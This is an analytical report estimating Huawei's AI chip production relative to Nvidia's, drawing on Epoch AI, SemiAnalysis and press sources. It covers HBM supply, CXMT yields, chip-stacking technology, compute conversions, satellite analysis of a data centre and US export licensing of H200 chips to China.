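Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls stopped legal sales. SemiAnalysis counted about 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Epoch AI uses a figure of 13 million 16 GB stacks for the whole stockpile. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that stockpile could supply at most 1.6 million chips.

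Epoch AI's estimate of what remained at the start of 2026 takes four steps:

- total stockpile: 13 million × 16 GB = 208 million GB
- Huawei's share, assumed to be 80%: 166 million GB
- used in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for packaging losses: 122 million GB
- left for 2026: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 910Cs after losses

This estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small change in the assumed stockpile changes it a lot. If the stockpile was only 11.4 million stacks, enough would have been left for about 150,000 chips, a little over half the original estimate.

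Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because Huawei smuggled in HBM during 2025, which let it save part of its stockpile. That brings the 2026 total to 430,000 910Cs, after which the old HBM is gone. Most of it was HBM2E, an older type too slow for the 950DT, so Huawei would have had to use it in 910Cs anyway.

The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of supplying China, assumed their unusually high revenue came from smuggled HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. This gives enough memory for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that HBM can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels, so the estimate may be too high.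 At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy a third as much memory.

### CXMT's ramp

Once its stockpile of HBM is gone, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT for more. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM. The last column divides those estimates by HBM's share of CXMT's wafer starts to get the company's total.

| Year | HBM wafers started per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Implied total DRAM wafers per month |
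|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 350,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

These numbers are a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can finish in the same year. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each rate only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Most chips completed in 2026 therefore use memory from wafers started when CXMT's HBM lines were still small. Without these two assumptions, the 2026 estimate would be about four times as high.

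Huawei also has to share CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of it in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028, plus all the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer assumed to make a tenth as much as CXMT. That would be enough for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026.

Even that number depends on Huawei shipping a 96 GB version of the 950DT instead of the 144 GB one. Both have four stacks and the same bandwidth, but the smaller version probably uses stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. Stacks of eight are easier to make, and the same amount of memory is enough for 50% more chips.

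### How good CXMT's memory is

By October 2026 CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B300, as The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported. Reuters reported in late October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

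Stacking magnifies small differences in quality because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If every loss came from stacking eight dies, a total yield of 25% for CXMT would mean that each layer succeeded 84% of the time, while SK Hynix's 70% would mean 96%. At those rates, twelve-layer stacks would have total yields of about 13% and 59%, putting CXMT even further behind.

Wafer counts overstate CXMT's usable output relative to SK Hynix's. At yields of 25% for CXMT and 70% for SK Hynix, CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month would produce about as much usable HBM3E as 11,000 at SK Hynix, if both got the same number of dies from each wafer.

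CXMT's decision to go ahead at such yields is some of the best evidence that HBM is the binding limit, because Chinese chipmakers would have little use for expensive, slower memory if they could easily get something better. Reuters reported that they could not get enough advanced memory to increase output, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

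The shortage could also limit the benefit of Huawei's next chip, the 960DT. It has twice the computing power of the 96 GB version of the 950DT but three times the memory, at 288 GB. If HBM is still the limit in 2027, the same supply would be enough for only a third as many chips, with a third less computing power in total. The 960DT is also likely to need better HBM. Its planned bandwidth is 9.6 TB/s, so if it uses eight stacks, each would have to deliver 1.2 TB/s, compared with 1 TB/s per stack on Nvidia's B300.

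### The case for a faster ramp

China will probably make much more HBM by 2030. CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue, according to the market researcher Counterpoint. It already processes hundreds of thousands of DRAM wafers a month. Most of the forecast growth in HBM through 2028 comes from switching existing capacity to HBM, so the growth could happen faster if CXMT solved its yield problem or the government pushed the company to switch sooner.

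Epoch AI is sceptical about Huawei's prospects, but it offers the most useful optimistic calculation because it states its assumptions. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. If the share of that capacity used for HBM also rises from 9% to 30%, CXMT's HBM capacity would grow about tenfold. XMC, JHICC, Swaysure and other companies are expected to add capacity too, and some estimates put China's total at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030.

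Epoch AI's high scenario assumes two million wafers a month, with 30% used for HBM. China would then start 600,000 HBM wafers a month, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculated that this would let Huawei produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, compared with under a million in 2026.

That calculation assumed the Ascend 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS in FP4, but Huawei has since announced 28 PFLOPS. If memory per chip stays as Epoch AI assumed, the range rises on paper to 21 to 32 million.

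But Huawei would then need far more silicon from SMIC. The 970, for example, is due to have 3.6 times the FP8 speed of the 950, while N+4 is only about 20% denser than N+3. Without faster clocks or better circuit design, each 970 would need three times as much compute silicon. A wafer that now gives 25 chips would give about eight if yield and die size stayed the same. More memory could therefore make SMIC's output the limit on production.

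### Chips without HBM

Huawei's 950PR probably gets around the HBM shortage by using memory similar to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower type in phones and laptops. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported image of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. CXMT can make LPDDR in volume. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of its expected total.

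HBM therefore limits only some of Huawei's chips. Without it, Huawei can still make processors for prefill and recommendation, but far fewer that are good at decode or training. Counting all Ascends together understates the memory problem.

The roadmap Huawei announced in September 2026 suggests it plans to use slower memory in some later chips, since the new 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's bandwidth. Epoch AI had seen no such plan in the earlier roadmap. Huawei has not said what memory the 960PR will use. If it is again something like LPDDR, Huawei could make the chip in large numbers even if CXMT's HBM falls short of expectations.

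### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term answer to its lack of EUV machines is LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits between two dies and stacks them. This fits more transistors in the same footprint without making them smaller. Signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

The connections between the dies have to be very dense. The solder bumps that join the layers in HBM are too large and too far apart, so LogicFolding uses hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads on the two dies directly together and fits far more connections into the same area.

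Huawei launched the first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). The video channel Geekerwan took one apart and found that the upper die was probably made on N+3 and the lower die probably on SMIC's older N+2 (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). Each major block of the processor spans both dies. In the fastest core, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die, and their cache, a small fast memory, is directly underneath.

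So far, Huawei has used LogicFolding cautiously. The lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). Stacking cache under logic is easier than stacking two layers of hot, active logic, and AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die.

Huawei reports that its new phone chip, compared with the previous one, has 54% more transistors per unit of area, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher top clock speed.

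- The density figure rises from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint. With two layers, that is an average of 119 million per layer, fewer than in the unfolded chip. LogicFolding saves space in the package but uses more silicon, so it would not help if SMIC's wafers were the limit.
- The power saving applies when the folded chip runs at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts, against 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts for its predecessor. Power rises roughly with clock speed and with the square of the voltage, so the lower settings alone would save about 39%. The benefit of folding is that, by Huawei's account, the chip performs equally well at those settings.
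- The higher clock speed needs the full 1.1 volts, so a user cannot have it together with the 41% power saving.

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several more generations of phone chips before putting it in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. Stacking dies is much harder in an AI chip. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and heat from one die has to escape through the other. AI dies are also larger, so each is more likely to have a defect, and if Huawei bonds them without testing them first, one bad die ruins the stack. At the defect rate implied by the 70% phone yield, about half of the stacks made from 137 mm² dies would work, but only 12% of those made from 400 mm² dies and under 2% of those made from 800 mm² dies.

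Testing the dies before bonding avoids most of that penalty, because the factory stacks only good ones. China has access to the main tools for bonding dies or whole wafers, which US controls do not cover, and Chinese firms have long experience in packaging. The controls do cover some equipment for making the vertical connections through the silicon, and that equipment becomes more important with three or more layers.

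Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint in 2031, which it equates to a 1.4 nm process. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend. If Feynman uses two layers of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class silicon, as Epoch AI assumes, it will fit more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint.

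## Estimating total computing output

Analysts estimate a company's total computing output by multiplying the number of chips of each type by the H100-equivalents per chip, then adding up the results. Epoch AI calculated its figure of less than 4% for 2026 this way, and McGuire used a similar method for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Neither Huawei nor Nvidia publishes full chip counts, so analysts have to infer them from memory supplies, revenue and press reports.

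### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's memory supply add up to 1.5 million Ascends of three types in 2026.

To convert them, Epoch AI divided each chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS, or, for the 910C, its FP16 speed by the H100's 989. Published FP16 figures for the 910C range from 780 to 800 TFLOPS, and the lower one reproduces Epoch AI's total:

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
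|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 780 ÷ 989 = 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51 | 162,000 |
| All three | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimated 5.9 million chips with 23 million H100-equivalents, an average of 3.9 per chip. Huawei's share of that is 3.8%. The gap is about 26 to 1, which Epoch AI rounds to 25, and it splits into two factors:

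- number of chips: 5.9 million ÷ 1.5 million = 3.9
- performance per chip: 3.9 ÷ 0.59 = 6.6

If Huawei made as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, with the same mix of types, it would produce only about 15% as much computing power.

The factor of 6.6 is a ratio of two averages, and Nvidia's average depends heavily on its newest chip. In 8-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and a Rubin to 8.8. For Nvidia's average to be 3.9 H100s per chip, about 1.3 million of its 5.9 million chips would have to be Rubins, and they would supply half of its computing power. But at the end of October, Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin. If Nvidia sold half that many Rubins in 2026 and replaced the rest with Blackwells, its total would be about 19 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's share would be 4.7%. With no Rubins, the share would be 6%.

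### How far off the 4% could be

Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at no more than 6% even at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Several of the assumptions on Huawei's side would push the share down:

- The Atlas 350 card, built around the 950PR, is 22% slower than the chip Huawei announced. If all 950PRs run at the card's speed, Huawei's total falls to about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of Nvidia's.
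- Smuggled HBM accounts for 80,000 of the 950DTs and indirectly for 150,000 of the 910Cs. Without those chips, Huawei's share would be 3.1%.
- Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds. By TPP, which credits the B300 for its fast FP4 arithmetic, each B300 counts as 3.4 H100s, and Huawei's share falls to about 3.2%.

Epoch AI's count of 1.5 million Ascend chips matches the number Huawei expected to ship, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's count, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. If Huawei ships fewer chips than it planned, both figures will be too high.

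Huawei's better chip, the 950DT, is in small supply. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 of them, which it plans to install in Inner Mongolia, would take half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

A share of 3% to 6% covers most of these possibilities. It describes peak speed on paper, which probably overstates Huawei's share in practice.

### Where the 1% figure comes from

Epoch AI also modelled Huawei's output if the company had only the HBM that CXMT and XMC make in China. In this scenario, Huawei's output stays at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

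For 2026, the scenario includes only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. They equal about 121,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges are wide, but even at their extremes Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

Epoch AI splits this gap into the amount of usable HBM each company gets and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

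- 2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

CXMT's expansion cuts the first factor more than sixfold. Most of that gain disappears because Nvidia's newer chips do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, while Huawei's improve slowly. More Chinese HBM would therefore help Huawei less each year unless its chips also got better.

The 1% scenario leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese but is not HBM, so it probably understates what Huawei could make without foreign parts. Adding the 750,000 950PRs to the 240,000 950DTs gives about 500,000 H100-equivalents for 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output.

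The same omission could matter in 2028. Huawei has since announced the 960PR, which may also not use HBM and is equivalent to about one H100 in FP8. A million of them would double Huawei's output in the scenario, to about 2% of Nvidia's.

Smuggling could in theory raise the share more. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

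### Counting memory bandwidth instead

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, but the decode stage of inference usually depends more on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Both percentages are about three times the corresponding figures for computing power in the same scenario.

These percentages leave out most of the Ascends that Huawei is making in 2026. The same method can be applied to all 1.5 million, dividing each chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 TB/s. Epoch AI lists the 950PR at the 1.6 TB/s that Huawei announced, slightly more than the Atlas 350 card delivers:

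- 950PR: 750,000 × 1.6 TB/s = 1.20 million TB/s
- 910C: 430,000 × 3.2 TB/s = 1.38 million TB/s
- 950DT: 320,000 × 4.0 TB/s = 1.28 million TB/s
- total: 3.86 million TB/s ÷ 3.35 = 1.15 million H100s' worth of bandwidth

Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's share is a little under 6% and the gap is about 18 to 1 instead of 26 to 1. Huawei does better on this measure because Nvidia has increased its chips' arithmetic speed faster than their memory bandwidth.

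The choice of measure also changes which Huawei chips matter most. The 950PR supplies 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 but only 31% of its memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that wants to serve a chatbot to many users will find that fewer than the total of 1.5 million chips are suitable.

### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

Estimates for a year that is already over still differ by a factor of four. The conversions below use the rates in Epoch AI's sales data, which count a 910C as about 0.77 H100s and a 910B as about 0.34:

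- The US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, they would equal about 150,000 H100s.
- McGuire assumed 400,000 910Cs in CFR's median case, equal to about 310,000 H100s.
- Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs, according to Epoch AI. Together they equal about 390,000 H100s.
- Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, counted 805,000 Ascends for SemiAnalysis, including 653,000 910Cs. They equal about 550,000 H100s.
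- Epoch AI settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, equal to 530,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000.
- McGuire assumed 800,000 910Cs in CFR's aggressive case, equal to about 620,000 H100s.

The Commerce Department's figure is probably too low as a count of all Ascend chips. Epoch AI suggests the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, leaving out those with TSMC dies or foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues judged the figure far off.

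The two highest published estimates, from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, are not independent. Epoch AI could not count Ascends itself, so it mostly adopted SemiAnalysis's number for the 910C, because SemiAnalysis had explained its work in much more detail than the others. Bernstein's separate estimate of 700,000 is similar in size but includes far fewer 910Cs.

### What the later counts do to CFR's conclusion

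Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 chips matches McGuire's aggressive assumption. McGuire described that number as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That looks like the firm's forecast for 2026, when Patel and colleagues expected there to be enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

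CFR's median case for 2025 is therefore out of date, and its aggressive case is close to the number of chips that now seems likely. Epoch AI's total for computing power is still about 14% below CFR's aggressive one, because a quarter of Epoch AI's 800,000 chips are the weaker 910Bs.

This changes McGuire's figures more than the conclusion that Nvidia is far ahead of Huawei and extending its lead. In the median case, Huawei's output of computing power falls from less than 3% of Nvidia's to 1% by 2027. In the aggressive case, it falls from 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

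Epoch AI's data show the same decline in Huawei's computing output relative to Nvidia's from 2025 to 2026. Nvidia's chips for the first three quarters of 2025 add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents, and Voronoi's *Ranked* gives 2.96 million for the fourth. Huawei's 530,000 were therefore about 6% of Nvidia's total in 2025, compared with 3.8% in 2026. Huawei's chip count grew by nearly 90%, but its computing power grew by only two thirds because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Nvidia's computing power grew to about two and a half times its 2025 level.

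McGuire and Epoch AI both put Huawei's total computing output at about 4% of Nvidia's for 2026, but the match is partly a coincidence. McGuire's aggressive case assumes two million Ascends, half of them 910Cs, worth about 1.3 million H100s. It also assumes 6.75 million Nvidia chips, worth roughly 30 million H100s when their FP4 speed is counted. Epoch AI's totals for both companies are about a quarter to a third lower. Dividing McGuire's Huawei total by Epoch AI's Nvidia total gives nearly 6%, while dividing Epoch AI's Huawei total by McGuire's Nvidia total gives about 3%.

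McGuire's forecast for 2027 now looks a little too low for Huawei. It assumed that Nvidia would sell some Rubin Ultras that year and that Huawei would sell only 950s. If every Nvidia chip is a Rubin and half of Huawei's four million Ascends are 960s, Huawei's share would be about 3.4% instead of 2%. But there may not be enough HBM to make that many Ascends.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 now looks less accurate. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer Ascends than in 2025 if it got no more foreign HBM. They knew that Huawei could use slower memory instead, but thought such memory unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR, which probably uses slower memory, now makes up half of the expected total.

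### Adding the other chip designers

Huawei and Nvidia are the largest designers in their countries, but both have domestic competitors. Adding these competitors widens the gap slightly.

The American total for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's data, with Voronoi's figures for the last quarter of Nvidia, Google and AMD:

- Nvidia: 8.9 million H100-equivalents
- Google, which designs chips called TPUs: 2.8 million
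- Amazon, which designs the Trainium line: 0.7 million
- AMD: 0.7 million

Google, Amazon and AMD together add almost half of Nvidia's computing output to the total. The estimate for Amazon is the least certain. Epoch AI lowered it to about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025 after Amazon disclosed how many it had deployed.

The best list for China is in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up all the chips each company has sold so far. Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends account for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The largest of the others are:

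- Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head: 470,000 chips, 70,500 H100-equivalents
- Cambricon: 170,000 chips, 44,000 H100-equivalents
- Hygon: 160,000 chips, 26,600 H100-equivalents
- Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin: 200,000 chips, 25,800 H100-equivalents

Five smaller designers compete with Huawei and have together sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei. But their chips are much weaker and add only 29% to Huawei's computing power, so comparing the number of chips sold greatly overstates the competitors' computing output.

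Applying that 29% to 2025 gives China about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, against 13.2 million for the four American companies. The ratio is about 19 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 for Nvidia and Huawei alone. The Chinese figure is rough, because ChinaTalk's totals cover several years and some stop in June 2025.

Among Huawei's competitors, the evidence is best for Cambricon because it publishes its sales, which it reported as 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres, leaving about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. At 0.26 H100-equivalents each, these add up to about 5% of Huawei's output.

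Cambricon has a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites. If they were all as fast as the 590, they would have the computing power of 130,000 H100s, or 15% of Huawei's expected output. Cambricon also uses HBM from CXMT, so some of its growth could reduce Huawei's output and add little to China's total.

Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice the computing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year.

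### Checking against Huawei's Horinger data centre

All these counts start from supply chains or company accounts. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) instead uses satellite pictures to study one of the largest AI data centres in China, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye both work with Epoch AI.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and converted that into an estimate of the power available for servers.

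The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out one zone because it has so few cooling towers that its buildings are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of servers in total. Water vapour above a tower and fans blurred by motion suggested that some of the buildings were in use. By November three were running, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

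Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. On that assumption, the three working buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equal in computing power to 81,000 H100s.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, is the largest in the world. It has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power, about 14 times as much as Horinger and more than all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 combined.

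If the estimated power is split about equally among the four buildings, the three in use have 215 megawatts. SemiAnalysis's power estimate for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 works out to about 1.5 kilowatts per 910C chip, including the network, so 215 megawatts could run nearly 150,000 chips. That would give the site about 10% of Colossus 2's computing power. This estimate is higher than Cottier and Bye's central figure for the site but well within their 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

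Horinger is better evidence against very low production counts than against very high ones. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in 2025, this one site would hold more than half a year's output. Cottier and Bye's count fits Epoch AI's sales data more easily, since it would mean Horinger had taken 11% of all 910Cs sold. But if Huawei had made twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates, the extra chips could be in other buildings without changing the pictures of Horinger.

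The study is also only partly independent, because it takes the types of chips from Epoch AI's own sales estimates. Huawei may have installed more cooling than it needs, or may use some of the space for ordinary cloud services. A comparison between two sites reflects both how much computing power each country has and how concentrated it is. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but many smaller sites could still add up to a large total.

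### Estimates that favour China more

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. This share is higher than the 4% figure because about two thirds of the total is foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented. Chinese-designed chips account for about 904,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.5% of the world total of 20 million that ChinaTalk uses.

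A separate ChinaTalk analysis also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents, starting from the computing power that Chinese AI models need. It estimated that need at a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that companies use only 20% of their chips' capacity at any time. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right.

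The most favourable estimate of Chinese production comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every advanced compute die China could produce. That would be about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is a useful upper limit because it leaves out the main obstacle to Huawei's production, the shortage of HBM.

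Huawei's prospects look best around 2030. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese HBM, the faster Ascend 980 that Huawei has since announced would allow it to produce 21 to 32 million H100-equivalents that year. Nvidia's expected output for 2028 is three to five times as much, and it will probably keep growing. The computing power of new AI chips worldwide has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate after 2028, it would be 20 to 30 times Huawei's by 2030.

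A commenter in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, because China may have its own EUV machines by then and American companies may run short of electricity. Both are possible, and together they would weaken any forecast that simply extends today's ratio. But the commenter expects China to be significantly behind in 2027, because American companies invest four to five times as much and get about twice as much computing power for their money.

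## Counting the US chips that Chinese firms can buy or rent

Chinese AI companies also use foreign chips, so estimates of Chinese production understate the computing power available to them. Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China, about 1.9 million come from foreign chips. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, although ChinaTalk's figure covers chips that companies have accumulated over several years.

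A Chinese company can buy powerful US chips under licence, buy weaker ones that need no licence, rent chips in data centres abroad, or buy smuggled chips. The rules changed several times in 2025 and 2026. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped its licensed sales and the US government restricted rentals.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China, in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. How much the H20 adds to China's supply depends on the measure. A million H20s equal only 150,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP), but about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, the stage when a model generates its output.

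On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the much more powerful H200 could go to approved customers in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The decision reportedly relied in part on a comparison of whole systems. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a report that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. That comparison does not account for how many more chips CloudMatrix needs or how few such systems Huawei can build.

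The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still needed a licence, but BIS would review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s (Federal Register, 2026). Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,800 and bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s, and so does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at 36,000. The H200 has about twice the TPP of Huawei's 950DT and a fifth more bandwidth.

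The rule attached several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take up foundry capacity that those customers need.
- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

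H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan go to the United States for testing before they are shipped to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff on their arrival in the United States. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out that taking a share of licensed chip sales could face legal obstacles, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids BIS to charge fees for licences. An import tariff may avoid both obstacles.

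BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore had some chance of approval to install H200s in Shenzhen, but little chance of getting them for its own data centre in Malaysia. That gave it a reason to rent them from a foreign operator there.

### Approved, shipped and installed

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The figures come from licence records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public on 19 November (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) lists approvals of 150,000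 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the approvals are easy to compare with Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026:

- computing power: 880,000 H100-equivalents approved, against 880,000 from Huawei
- memory bandwidth: 880,000 × 4.8 TB/s = 4.2 million TB/s approved, against 3.9 million from Huawei

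In about five months, BIS licensed as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. The licensed total may be somewhat higher, because an MI325X can count for up to 1.3 H100s under the rule's limit. The licensed chips would also be more useful for training, because all of them have fast HBM, while half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs with slow memory.

The approvals permit sales, but the records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong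 Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to import limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

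Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | more than 3.4 million | by 11 May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | by 11 May 2026 |
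| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November 2026 |
| Obtained by large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each at several companies | early November 2026 |
| Installed and running | not reported | – |

The chips in Hong Kong are of little use there because the city doesn't have enough electricity for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers. Huawei's four finished buildings with dense cooling at Horinger have an estimated total of 286 megawatts for servers.

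### What Nvidia's sales figures suggest

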